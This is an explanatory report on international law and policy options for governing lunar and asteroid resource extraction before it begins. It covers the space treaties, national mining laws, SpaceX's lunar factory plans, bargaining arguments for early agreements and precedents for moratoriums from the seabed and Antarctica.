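# Rules for space resources that could be put in place before extraction starts

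## What law already applies to space resources, and why does timing matter?

Space resource extraction means removing material such as water ice, metals or regolith (the loose rock and dust that covers the Moon and many asteroids) from a celestial body for use or sale. Most current interest is in ice, because operators could make rocket fuel from it on site instead of launching fuel from Earth at great expense. *Space Mining*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on space mining law, reports that at least 14 space agencies count the use of local materials among the capabilities that long missions will need. But no company or state yet extracts space resources on a commercial scale, and no treaty with wide membership specifies how anyone may do it.

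Governments that want rules in place before extraction starts have several options. They could agree to an interim moratorium, which would pause extraction for a time. They could sign a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, or apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect. They could also write clauses that let rules lapse or change, or keep a public registry of who intends to work where. Any of these would add to existing law, most of which dates from the 1960s.

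### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, and the Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy organisation, counted 116 parties to it. Four of its articles are relevant to mining, although none contains the word.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets all states explore and use outer space and celestial bodies without discrimination, and guarantees free access to every area of a celestial body. Use must be for the benefit and in the interests of all countries, whatever their level of development. The treaty does not define "use", so it is unclear from the text whether the term includes digging up ice, or whether one operator may keep others away from the site.

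Under the non-appropriation rule in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for what its nationals, including private firms, do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. In practice, the treaty applies to a mining company through its government.

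Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to the interests of the other parties. If a state expects its own activity, or a company's, to cause potentially harmful interference with others, it must consult them before going ahead. A state that fears interference may ask for consultation. It is unclear how much care "due regard" requires, or whether a state must change its plans after consulting.

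### Does taking material count as appropriation?

The United States interprets Article II's ban on appropriation as covering natural resources only while they are "in place", as Cyrus Vance, then Secretary of State, told a Senate committee in 1979. On this view, a state or a company may own resources once they have been removed. Fishing on the high seas follows the same logic. No state may own the water, but every state may fish there on a first-come-first-served basis, as Reynolds, Verdon and colleagues explained in *Resource Extraction in Outer Space*, a 2024 panel of the American Society of International Law.

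Other governments have rejected that reading or leaned towards a different model. Dmitry Rogozin, who then headed the Russian space agency, said in 2020 that any attempt to privatise the Moon would be illegal. Indonesia told the UN's committee on outer space in 2021 that existing principles, including non-appropriation and the "common heritage" of humankind, govern space resources. The common heritage principle underlies the rules for deep seabed minerals, under which an operator needs the approval of an international authority and would owe it royalties to share among states.

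*Space Mining* tests the American position against the customary rules of treaty interpretation. The ordinary meaning of "national appropriation" does not settle the question, because the phrase has no everyday sense and appears nowhere else in international law. The surrounding articles and the preamble neither support nor exclude property in extracted material. There is also little later practice to consider. Sotheby's sold three Moon rocks from a Soviet probe for $442,500 in 1993 and again for $855,000 in 2018, but nothing indicates that Moscow approved either sale, so the auctions are weak evidence of how governments read the treaty.

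During the treaty negotiations in October 1966, the French delegate asked whether "use" meant only exploration or also exploitation, and said it was hard at present to imagine extracting minerals from the Moon. The Soviet delegate answered that no human activity on a celestial body could justify national appropriation, and that it would be unwise to set rules for situations nobody could yet judge. *Space Mining* concludes that the negotiators left ownership of extracted material for later, and that the American reading is "at least tenable". That seems right on the record it presents, though some of it points the other way. In August 1966 a Belgian delegate noted, apparently without contradiction, that several delegations took non-appropriation to cover private property titles as well as sovereignty.

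### The Moon Agreement and four national laws

Governments returned to the question once, in the Moon Agreement of 1979. In Article 11, the parties declare the Moon and its resources the common heritage of humankind and agree to set up an international regime for exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". Lawyers disagree over whether that promise also suspends extraction until the regime exists. The UN General Assembly adopted the text by consensus, but the United Nations' record of the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists only 17 parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

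The United States opposed the agreement soon after its adoption and later passed its own law. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles US citizens and companies to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" space resources that they obtain in accordance with applicable law, including the country's international obligations. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 and offered subsidies to mining companies that incorporate there. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2019 with a law that anticipates commercial mining but leaves the licensing rules for later. Japan's 2021 law lets companies apply for government permission to extract and use space resources.

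A statute of this kind can settle, in the courts of the country that passed it, who owns a tonne of ice, which is much of what an investor wants to know. It cannot oblige Russia or Indonesia to agree. Parties' later practice counts in interpreting a treaty only if it establishes their agreement, and the practice of four states out of more than a hundred falls well short of that. *Space Mining* treats private title as a smaller problem than leaving regulation to national law alone. Companies could choose the state with the laxest licensing, as shipowners do with flags of convenience, and the practices of firms from one country could become customary law for everyone.

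### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent usually takes two steps. A government first signs the text, which shows that it intends to join and, under the general law of treaties, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It then formally consents by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. A state that did not sign in time can join in a single step, called accession. The treaty is not binding until it enters into force, typically after a set number of states have ratified it.

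The dates in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, show the whole sequence. The Moon Agreement opened for signature in December 1979. The Philippines, Uruguay and Chile ratified in 1981 and the Netherlands in 1983. Austria became the fifth on 11 June 1984, and the agreement entered into force for those five states thirty days later. France signed in 1980 and India in 1982, but neither has ratified, so the agreement binds neither. Leaving is possible too. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, gave notice in January 2023 and was out a year later. (The database also lists Colombia as a party since March 2024, which would make 18.)

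The time from signature to entry into force varies widely among treaties. The Outer Space Treaty took under nine months, entering into force in 1967. The Moon Agreement took about four and a half years, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nearly twelve, from December 1982 to November 1994. A newer treaty on biodiversity in the high seas required sixty ratifications. Reynolds and colleagues noted that in April 2024, ten months after its adoption, 88 states had signed it and two had ratified it. It entered into force in January 2026. These figures exclude the years of negotiation before each treaty.

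Governments can agree on non-binding principles without waiting for parliaments to ratify them. A state that departs from the principles risks criticism but breaks no legal obligation. The US-led Artemis Accords are non-binding, as are the draft principles on space resources now before a UN working group. Seventy governments had signed the Accords by July 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026). Non-binding principles can still affect how a treaty is interpreted, because lawyers count official statements as state practice. *Space Mining* describes the Accords as part of an American effort to build up such practice.

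### What anyone has extracted so far

Space missions have so far returned only a few samples from the Moon and asteroids. The United States brought back lunar material between 1969 and 1972, the Soviet Union between 1970 and 1976, and China in 2020 and 2024. Japan has returned grains from two asteroids, and NASA returned some from a third, Bennu, in 2023. China launched a probe in 2025 to sample another asteroid, Kamo'oalewa. All of these missions are scientific. NASA went slightly beyond science in 2020, when it contracted to buy small amounts of regolith from four companies once they had collected it. The companies do not have to bring the material back to Earth, because the stated purpose was to set a precedent for its sale.

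The nearest large programme is NASA's Moon Base. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, describes its phases: robotic scouting of the lunar south pole for promising sites, then power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, and finally a habitable outpost. On 7 November 2026 NASA named eight companies, among them SpaceX, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin, that may compete for up to $10 billion in delivery contracts over the next decade. Separate awards cover drones to survey the surface before astronauts arrive. The announced work covers delivering equipment and keeping it running. It does not include mining for sale, though the same landers and power systems would serve a mine.

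### SpaceX's lunar factories

SpaceX has gone further than any other company in describing industry on the Moon. *Pure insanity* (Gerut, 2026) summarises its plan from the company's regulatory filings and first earnings call. SpaceX would mine regolith for aluminium, titanium and silicon and build satellites from them in lunar factories. The satellites would carry computers for running AI, with chips brought from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher called a "mass driver" would then throw the satellites off the surface without rockets. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that launching from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch from Earth, and that the factories would be fully robotic because human crews would cost too much and run too many risks.

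Interlune (2026), a company with its own interest in lunar mining, highlighted a section of the filing titled "Establish the Lunar Economy", which also covers making fuel, water and solar power systems on the surface. This is space resource extraction in the full sense, on a scale nobody had in mind in 1966.

SpaceX has been much vaguer about dates than about engineering. In February 2026 Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the company had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it could potentially achieve in under ten years. Work on a Mars city would begin in five to seven years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026). In August he told investors that the lunar factories would arrive "faster than you think", according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. The firmest date in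 SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is for AI satellites built on Earth, which the company expects to start deploying in orbit "as early as 2028". By August, SpaceX had disclosed no robot deployment plan, budget or timeline for the lunar factories, as eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026) noted.

Musk's past dates have slipped. Not long before February he promised five uncrewed flights to Mars in 2026 and crewed ones in 2028. NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 to land astronauts on the Moon with a target of 2024, and that date has moved back year after year. His plans also depend on Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket. Musk put the company's present capacity at about 2,500 tons to orbit a year and the goal for Starship at a million, a four-hundredfold rise. A former SpaceX engineer told Gerut that Musk is "usually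 off by a few years". Even if the ten-year figure slipped by five years, the Moon city would be built around 2041. To be in force by then, a treaty that took as long as the law of the sea convention to enter into force would have to be ready for signature before 2030.

### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general argument for hurry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI research effort to match that of all human scientists combined, probably within two decades, and then to keep growing far faster than any human workforce could. They estimate that this would more likely than not compress a century of technological progress, including advances in robotics, into less than ten years.

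From this, MacAskill and Moorhouse derive an "industrial explosion". In today's economy, machines complement human workers, so a shortage of people eventually limits how much more machines can add to output. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, that limit would disappear. Robots would mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power plants needed to make still more. Based on how fast existing factories and robots can be manufactured, MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. They acknowledge that growth would start gradually, since people must help build the first capable robots, and that the general-purpose robots of 2025 were very clumsy.

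They use energy to illustrate how far growth could go. Humanity produces the equivalent of roughly 0.01% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. Producing a hundred times more would take about 1% of that sunlight, which they equate to capturing what falls on less than 2% of oceans or deserts. Solar farms in space could capture more than a billion times that amount.

If output doubled once a year, which is within the range of doubling times above, it would grow more than twentyfold in the four and a half years that the Moon Agreement waited for its fifth ratification. It would grow about 4,000-fold in the twelve years that the law of the sea convention took to enter into force. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that many institutions run on fixed schedules and would not speed up along with the technology. They also worry that first movers could build huge solar farms in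 space, which others would struggle to dislodge whatever the legal doubts. They recommend starting preparations now, including work on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth.

The parties to the Moon Agreement promised to negotiate rules for exploiting space resources when exploitation is "about to become feasible". That leaves enough time if they have a decade's notice, but if robots can take a mine from pilot plant to industrial scale in two or three years, talks that begin at that point will end after the best sites have been taken.

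The hypothesis is weaker as a forecast of space mining than as a forecast of growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that industry has used only a tiny fraction of Earth's accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon, and that a hundredfold increase in energy is available without leaving the planet. On their account, the first several doublings need nothing from the Moon. But at one doubling a year, a hundredfold increase takes less than seven years, so the delay before industry needs space resources may be short.

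### The case that extraction stays slow

Many informed people do not expect extraction to start soon. Reynolds and colleagues found in 2024 that extraction did not yet have an economically viable business case, and that even where water or helium-3 exists on the Moon, there may be no physical way to extract it. Nishant and Saini, reporting on the SpaceX filing for Reuters in May 2026, wrote that asteroid mining and energy production on the Moon appear "nowhere near feasibility". The German broadcaster DW cited industry analysts who expect large-scale asteroid mining in the 2040s or later.

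SpaceX told investors much the same. In the filing, it listed asteroid mining and manufacturing on the Moon among industries that do not exist today, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Revealed the 100-Year Plan for Its Business* (2026), and it warned that its lunar plans depend on unproven technologies and may never make money. Companies write such warnings partly to limit their legal liability, so the warnings are weak evidence of what management believes. The physical obstacles are better evidence. Lunar dust is abrasive and electrically charged, and it clings to solar panels. Temperatures swing from minus 300 degrees Fahrenheit to above the boiling point of water. Night lasts two weeks, so operations there would probably need nuclear power.

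Earlier enthusiasm for mining in space and on the deep seabed has also been a poor guide to what happened. Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining company, lobbied hard for the 2015 American law and has since folded. Negotiators finished the basic rules for the deep seabed in 1982. By April 2024 the responsible authority had signed exploration contracts with 22 contractors, but nobody had begun commercial mining there.

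Much of the disagreement is about the costs of launch and labour. SpaceX's management believes Starship can eventually cut the price of reaching orbit by 99% or more, and the industrial explosion would make robot labour cheap. If both happened, the lack of a business case in 2024 would be weak evidence about whether extraction would be profitable in the 2030s, but if neither does, lunar ice could go unmined for decades.

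Slow extraction would not delay every conflict, however. Good sites are few because the ice lies in permanently shadowed craters near the poles, mostly at the south pole, and only some nearby crater rims have almost constant sunlight for power. NASA intends to build its outpost in that region, and China and Russia agreed in 2021 to plan a lunar research station. Two operators could want the same sunlit rim years before either sold any ice, and they would have to work with Article IX's duty to consult.

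## Is it better to commit before extraction starts or to wait?

Governments could agree on who gets the lunar ice and the sunlit crater rims before anyone builds there, or they could wait until they know what the sites are worth and who can reach them. In August 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, published a case for delaying large-scale use of space resources. In March 2026, it published a case for making some deals early.

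### The argument for committing early

The argument for early commitment has four premises:

1. Someone may gain a lead that lets them take most of the resources in space.
2. Nobody yet knows who that will be.
3. Each contender would rather have a guaranteed share than gamble on getting everything or nothing.
4. An agreement signed now would still constrain the winner later.

If all four are true, rivals can agree today on a division that the winner would later refuse. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to home insurance ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). A homeowner and an insurer can both gain by agreeing to a policy against lightning damage, but only if they agree before lightning strikes.

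Suppose two rivals, A and B, have equal chances of winning a race for the Moon's resources, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that each rival values a share *s* of the resources at √*s*, so extra resources matter less to it the more it already has. The first quarter of the resources is then worth as much to a rival as the remaining three quarters.

Racing is worth ½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5 to each rival. A guaranteed share *s* is worth √*s*, so each rival prefers any guaranteed share above 25% to the race. Both therefore gain from any split between 25:75 and 75:25, and an even split is worth about 0.71 to each. But once A has won, it holds the whole, which is worth 1 to it, and it has no selfish reason to accept less.

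### Favourites and gamblers

The rival that is more likely to win will ask for more. On the square-root valuation, a rival with probability *p* of winning will accept no less than *p*² of the total. The table gives the least each side would accept at different odds, and how much of the total remains to bargain over. The last column gives the remainder under a more cautious valuation that Forethought uses.

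| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the underdog would accept | Left to bargain over (square root) | Left to bargain over (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% | 84% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.3% | 10% | 37% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 9% |

In Forethought's example, the United States and China compete for a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that the loser cannot stop the winner from taking what it wants. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each side values resources by their logarithm, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each side would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an even split would give it 5,000. Both sides would accept an even split unless one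 side's chance of winning fell below about 8%. If they valued resources by their square root instead, that threshold would be about 29%. So how long a fair deal remains possible depends heavily on how cautious governments are, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

Forethought also shows that, whatever the starting odds, both sides should expect the amount left to bargain over to shrink with time. News can move the odds either way, but a move away from even reduces that amount by more than an equal move towards even would increase it. In its logarithmic example, the underdog is keener to sign early, while the favourite has a reason to hold out for better terms. The underdog could offer the favourite a larger share to sign now, and both would still gain.

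The result changes more if a party does not mind risk. If two rivals have even odds and value resources in direct proportion to their amount, they gain nothing from an even split, because half the total is worth as much to them as a 50% chance of all of it. If only A is indifferent to risk, A insists on at least 50% and B will still accept 25%, so a deal is possible, but B's caution leaves it with between 25% and 50%. A government that mainly wants to dominate its rival may prefer the gamble to any split.

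Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. Suppose instead that each side believes it has an 80% chance of winning all the resources, and that the value it places on a share grows with the share's square root. Each then demands at least 64% of the resources, and the demands add up to 128%. If both sides are equally confident, a deal is possible only while each puts its own chances below about 71%.

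The gains also depend on how badly the loser does. In another of Forethought's examples, one party gets 100 units and the other gets 25, and each has an equal chance of winning. If each party values units by their square root, each would accept a guaranteed share of about 56 of the 125 units. That leaves only 10% to bargain over, compared with 50% when the winner takes everything. A race for lunar ice probably resembles this milder contest, because a company that loses one crater can try another. The argument for fixing shares early is therefore stronger for solar power on the scale that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine than for the first mines on the Moon.

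Rivals may also be unsure how much there will be to share. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units if space resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they do not. The two outcomes are equally likely. Annie is indifferent to risk and Bob is cautious, so they agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in the good case and she will give him 8 in the bad one. The deal raises Annie's expected holding from 55 units to 66. It also raises the guaranteed amount that Bob would consider as good as his uncertain share, from 31.6 units to 35.5. A country with no space programme could make a similar trade with a mining power, giving up part of its claim if resources prove plentiful in return for a guaranteed minimum.

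### Can latecomers dislodge the first arrivals?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares space resources to land. Russia expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and the modern state remains powerful largely because of that land. In space, a country or company could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one without attacking anybody, because nobody owns the resources it would take. MacAskill and Moorhouse think clear rules would help even without a world police force, because other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if seizing resources plainly broke international law.

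It is less certain that a lead in space would be permanent. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a nation with mines and factories already in space could expand slowly and stealthily until it reached critical mass. But its author also thinks a huge advantage in intelligence on Earth might be enough to beat a rival with far more energy. On the Moon, how long a lead lasts depends largely on the type of site. A miner who exhausts an ice deposit has to move on, but an operator with a power station on one of the few sunlit rims could stay for decades.

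### The argument for waiting

The argument for waiting has three premises:

1. Governments know little about how extraction will work and will know much more later.
2. Bad rules are hard to change once states have adopted them.
3. Nothing irreversible will happen while governments wait.

The Soviet delegate was relying on the first of these in 1966 when he thought it unwise to set rules for situations nobody could judge. The Outer Space Treaty gives his view some support. It refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the Moon mattered most, although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources. *Space governance*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the risk of locking in a worse framework than people could design later among the main objections to setting the agenda now.

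Early rules could also entrench whoever is powerful when governments write them. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong forum post, makes this objection to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them, so those who are rich today permanently end up with much more of the universe. The post compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the state gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few insiders gained control of the companies.

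The post also warns that if people expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they will grab as much as they can beforehand and fight any safety measure that delays their gains. Governments could do the same. A formula that gave each state a share of the Moon according to its number of landers would encourage a rush to send landers. The post proposes banning the sale of shares, or leaving most resources unallocated for now.

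The effect on investment depends on the rule. 80,000 Hours argues that a duty to share all resources and all solar power would leave little or no incentive to reach them, but it also thinks having no clear rules could encourage a risky race to seize resources. An early rule that protected a miner's title, or charged a modest royalty only on very large profits, would probably deter far fewer investors than one that required equal sharing.

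The weakest premise in the case for waiting is that nothing irreversible will happen in the meantime. If governments postpone the rules but extraction goes ahead, the first companies to arrive will settle much of the question themselves. 80,000 Hours describes an uncoordinated free-for-all, in which the most expansionist groups come to dominate, as another form of lock-in. Waiting keeps options open only if the miners also wait, which would itself require an agreement.

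### Would later AI make early rules pointless?

Some sceptics think setting rules for space resources now matters little because superintelligence will arrive before large-scale extraction. They argue that an AI that does not share human aims will take over and make the rules irrelevant, while one that does share them can write better rules than anyone could now. They conclude that the effort should go into making AI safe.

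MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems, such as searching for drugs by hand when AI will soon do it far better. They reject it for space governance because some opportunities will close before the AI can help. Superintelligence would not necessarily make treaty negotiations much faster. Precedents also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027 and pointed out that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. And once superintelligence exists, the uncertainty that makes rivals willing to share may be gone, and even a very good AI adviser could not restore the winner's reason to compromise.

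Early rules could be useful for that reason, but they might not last. 80,000 Hours worries that later decisions will "wash out" early work on space governance, particularly if transformative AI changes the political order. This is a serious objection to spending much effort on detailed mining codes now. But it also makes lock-in less of a concern, because a rule that later governments can easily discard is unlikely to constrain them.

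### MacAskill's case for delaying extraction

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues for delaying widespread resource extraction and space settlement. He thinks people are not yet wise enough to decide how to use space resources. He also fears that the default rule will be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab a resource holds it indefinitely.

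His proposals range from treaties to informal norms. States could ban the ownership or use of certain types or quantities of resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims them. These restrictions could be temporary, or could take effect only after a specified event, such as an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement) or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests that new space laws include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. He expects little resistance to this clause.

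The 1% trigger would need careful drafting. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so 1% is a little over $1 trillion. 80,000 Hours cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the private space industry could be worth more than that by 2040, without counting mining. If the trigger counted satellite services, the restrictions could start before anyone had extracted anything. If it counted only extraction, they would start after the industry had become very large and had plenty of money for lobbying.

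MacAskill thinks the United States and China could both gain from restraint. An economy that doubled every six months would destabilise the leaders in charge of it, and people who already hold power have little reason to gamble on a new world order. He thinks even a strong favourite should be willing to share, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. The square-root valuation supports him, since a favourite with an 80% chance of taking everything would accept as little as a guaranteed 64%.

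However, he thinks the world will probably not choose to delay, because the people who could negotiate limits regard very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years as extremely unlikely. By the time they change their minds, they may have only a few years left to act.

### Forethought's case for some early deals

Forethought's March 2026 paper agrees that people should usually postpone permanent decisions until they understand more, but argues that always waiting would rule out deals that depend on shared ignorance. The deal it most favours is a division of resources between great powers, partly because a future with at least two independent systems would allow comparison, competition and trade between people with different values. The paper also considers this kind of deal the hardest to achieve. A reader of Forethought's summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI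 outcomes?*, replied that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals throughout history.

Forethought proposes several safeguards against unwise bargains:

- Only parties that can show they understand the stakes could enter a deal.
- An impartial body could cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it, given what it could have known at the time. Regret at having lost the bet would not be enough.
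- Society could cap how much anyone may commit early, for example at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.
- Deals could settle who owns resources and leave open what owners may do with them, so that later rules could still ban weapons or other serious harms.

Forethought designed most of these safeguards for individuals. A cap would be the easiest to apply to states, since negotiators could divide a tenth of the known ice sites and leave the rest open. A test of understanding would be awkward, because no government would let a foreign examiner decide whether it was wise enough to sign a treaty. Cancellation would need a tribunal that the winner would respect even when it had the most to gain from ignoring the ruling. Forethought concedes that none of the safeguards would perfectly separate good deals from bad ones, and it leans towards gradually permitting the most promising deals.

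### Would an early division guarantee dictators a share?

If the great powers divide space among themselves and some are dictatorships, an enforceable agreement would protect each dictator's share. Settlers there might live under dictatorship for as long as the agreement lasted, and the democracies would have promised not to interfere. Some people find this morally worse than having no agreement.

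At even odds, though, an even split leaves the share of space a dictator can expect to control unchanged at half. It replaces a 50% chance that a dictator gets everything with the certainty that a dictator gets half. Someone who most fears a single tyranny with no exit should prefer the split, but someone who thinks no permanent tyranny of any size is acceptable may prefer to race, since a race offers a chance of avoiding one. The objection to splitting is stronger if the dictatorship is less likely to win. If its chance is only 20%, an even split raises its expected share from 20% to 50%.

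Agreements that settle who owns resources but not how they are used would help, because states could still forbid slavery or torture everywhere. The objection is also much weaker for mining in the next few decades, because a right to extract ice from one crater for 20 years would give a dictator some fuel and perhaps some prestige, but no population to rule.

### Procedure and shares

States can commit to an allocation, such as giving one state 20% of the sites or charging miners a fixed royalty. They can also commit to a procedure for making decisions, which might specify who must give notice, which body hears disputes, what majority can adopt a rule, and what event obliges everyone to negotiate. The Moon Agreement's promise to negotiate a regime later is a procedural commitment, because it doesn't allocate any sites or revenue.

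Most of the reasons for waiting apply to rules that set shares, such as royalties, which nobody can sensibly fix without knowing the industry's costs. A procedural rule, such as a duty to publish the location of a planned mine, is useful whether the mine produces water or titanium. There is therefore a stronger case for agreeing early on procedures than on shares, and that case does not depend on rivals being risk-averse.

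Procedures are never entirely neutral, since a voting rule determines who can block a decision. MacAskill notes that such rules are hard to change because any change shifts the balance of power. Procedures also do little to preserve the bargain in the worked example. If states agree only to negotiate later, they will already know who is ahead when they do, and Forethought warns that the terms will then reflect the stronger party's position. If the talks fail, the company already on the site keeps it.

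The evidence seems to favour firm early commitments on procedure and only small ones on shares. The procedural commitments would include a default rule in case negotiations fail, such as a limit on the area from which any operator may exclude others. A modest guaranteed minimum for every state would keep some of the insurance value of a larger commitment and do less harm if the figures turned out to be wrong.

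### Four tests for a legal device

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any device for governing extraction in advance.

1. **How fast does it bind?** Rivals are most willing to share while they are uncertain who will win, so a treaty that takes twelve years to enter into force may miss the period when it could do most good. Non-binding principles would be quicker but weaker.
2. **Whom does it bind?** An agreement does little if the states able to mine stay outside it, as the main space powers did with the Moon Agreement. It must also make it hard for companies to move to a country that has not joined.
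3. **Can the parties correct it?** Early rules will contain mistakes. There should be some way to fix them without a new treaty, but one that does not let the winner rewrite the terms alone. A clause that makes it easy to escape a bad bargain also makes it easy to escape a fair one.
4. **Does it survive defection?** A party that gains a large lead may simply break its promise. Forethought thinks cooperation can last if each side can observe what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. A device should also give the remaining parties a reason to keep complying after one of them has cheated or left.

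## Could extraction be suspended while rules are written?

An interim moratorium would suspend extraction until governments had written rules for it or a set time had passed. No government has signed one for space resources, unless the Moon Agreement implies one. But governments have tried interim moratoriums for the deep seabed, Antarctica, the Arctic Ocean and anti-satellite weapons, mostly before anyone had made money from the activity.

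### What a moratorium has to specify

A ban on removing any material would stop scientific missions such as China's and Japan's sample returns, so drafters usually exempt research. The exemption needs limits, because a state could run a small lunar mine under the pretext of research. After the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan continued killing whales under research permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as scientific research.

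Governments could instead ban only commercial sales. A space agency could then dig ice for its own rockets, but NASA's 2020 contracts to buy regolith would have broken the rule. Alternatively, governments could ban extraction above a limit, such as 100 tonnes of ice a year from any one crater. Companies could still test their equipment, but someone would have to measure how much ice they extracted.

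An exemption for on-site use would matter far more on the Moon than on the seabed. Seabed ore is worth nothing until a ship brings it ashore, but most lunar ice would be turned into fuel on site, and SpaceX's planned factories would use regolith close to where they dug it. A moratorium with this exemption would therefore permit most of the extraction now planned.

Who declares the suspension also matters. The UN General Assembly can recommend one by majority vote but cannot impose it. The UN's committee on outer space decides by consensus, so a single member can block a suspension. A few states with the ability to mine could make a treaty among themselves. A government can also act alone by refusing to authorise its companies' activities in space, since Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires them to have its approval. If every state whose companies could mine withheld licences, extraction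 would stop without a treaty, but any one of those states could restart it by granting a licence.

A moratorium can end on a set date, like a sunset clause, or on an event such as the adoption of a mining code. With a set date, companies that dislike the draft rules can stall until it passes. If the suspension ends only when states agree on rules, states that oppose mining can prolong it by refusing to agree. Drafters therefore also have to say whether the suspension continues or lapses if the talks fail.

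### The seabed resolution of 1969

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2574 D, which declared that states and companies must refrain from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed, and that nobody should recognise claims to the area in the meantime. Sixty-two states voted for it, 28 voted against and 28 abstained. Most of the support came from developing countries. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan, which had seabed mining technology or could soon acquire it, voted against.

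Companies continued to pursue seabed mining despite the resolution. In 1974 an American firm, Deepsea Ventures, claimed exclusive rights to a site in the Pacific and asked the State Department to protect them. The department declined to recognise the claim, so the resolution's provision against recognising claims was followed better than the rest of it. In 1978 a consortium lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules (lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese) from the Pacific floor as a test. By 1982 the United States, West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan had all passed laws to license their own seabed miners.

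The American law did bar commercial recovery until 1988, partly to leave time for the treaty talks. Nobody mined the international seabed commercially before then or for decades afterwards. Low metal prices and high costs explain this better than the resolution does, since the states that might have mined had rejected it from the start.

### Antarctic minerals

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has no provisions on mining. During the 1970s, as oil prices rose and a drilling ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea, the treaty's consultative parties (the states with a vote in its meetings) worried that a discovery would reopen their dispute over who owned the continent. In 1977 they urged their nationals and other states to refrain from exploring for or exploiting Antarctic minerals while the parties worked towards agreed rules. The restraint was voluntary and had no end date, and it held through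 eleven years of talks.

The talks produced a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Before mining could begin in any area, a commission would have had to agree by consensus to open it. Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it. Australia and France refused to join in 1989, after an oil spill off the Antarctic Peninsula and the much larger *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. Both countries claim territory in Antarctica, and the convention could not enter into force without the claimant states.

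Australia and France pressed for a ban instead, and got one in the Madrid Protocol of 1991. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The protocol needed ratification by all 26 states that were then consultative parties, which took until January 1998, and the voluntary restraint applied in the meantime.

Under Article 25, the mining ban continues unless states replace it, though many people believe it expires in 2048. The consultative parties can change the protocol at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties that includes three-quarters of the original 26. The amendment then needs ratification by three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all of the original 26. The ban also cannot be lifted unless a binding regime is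 in force that can decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

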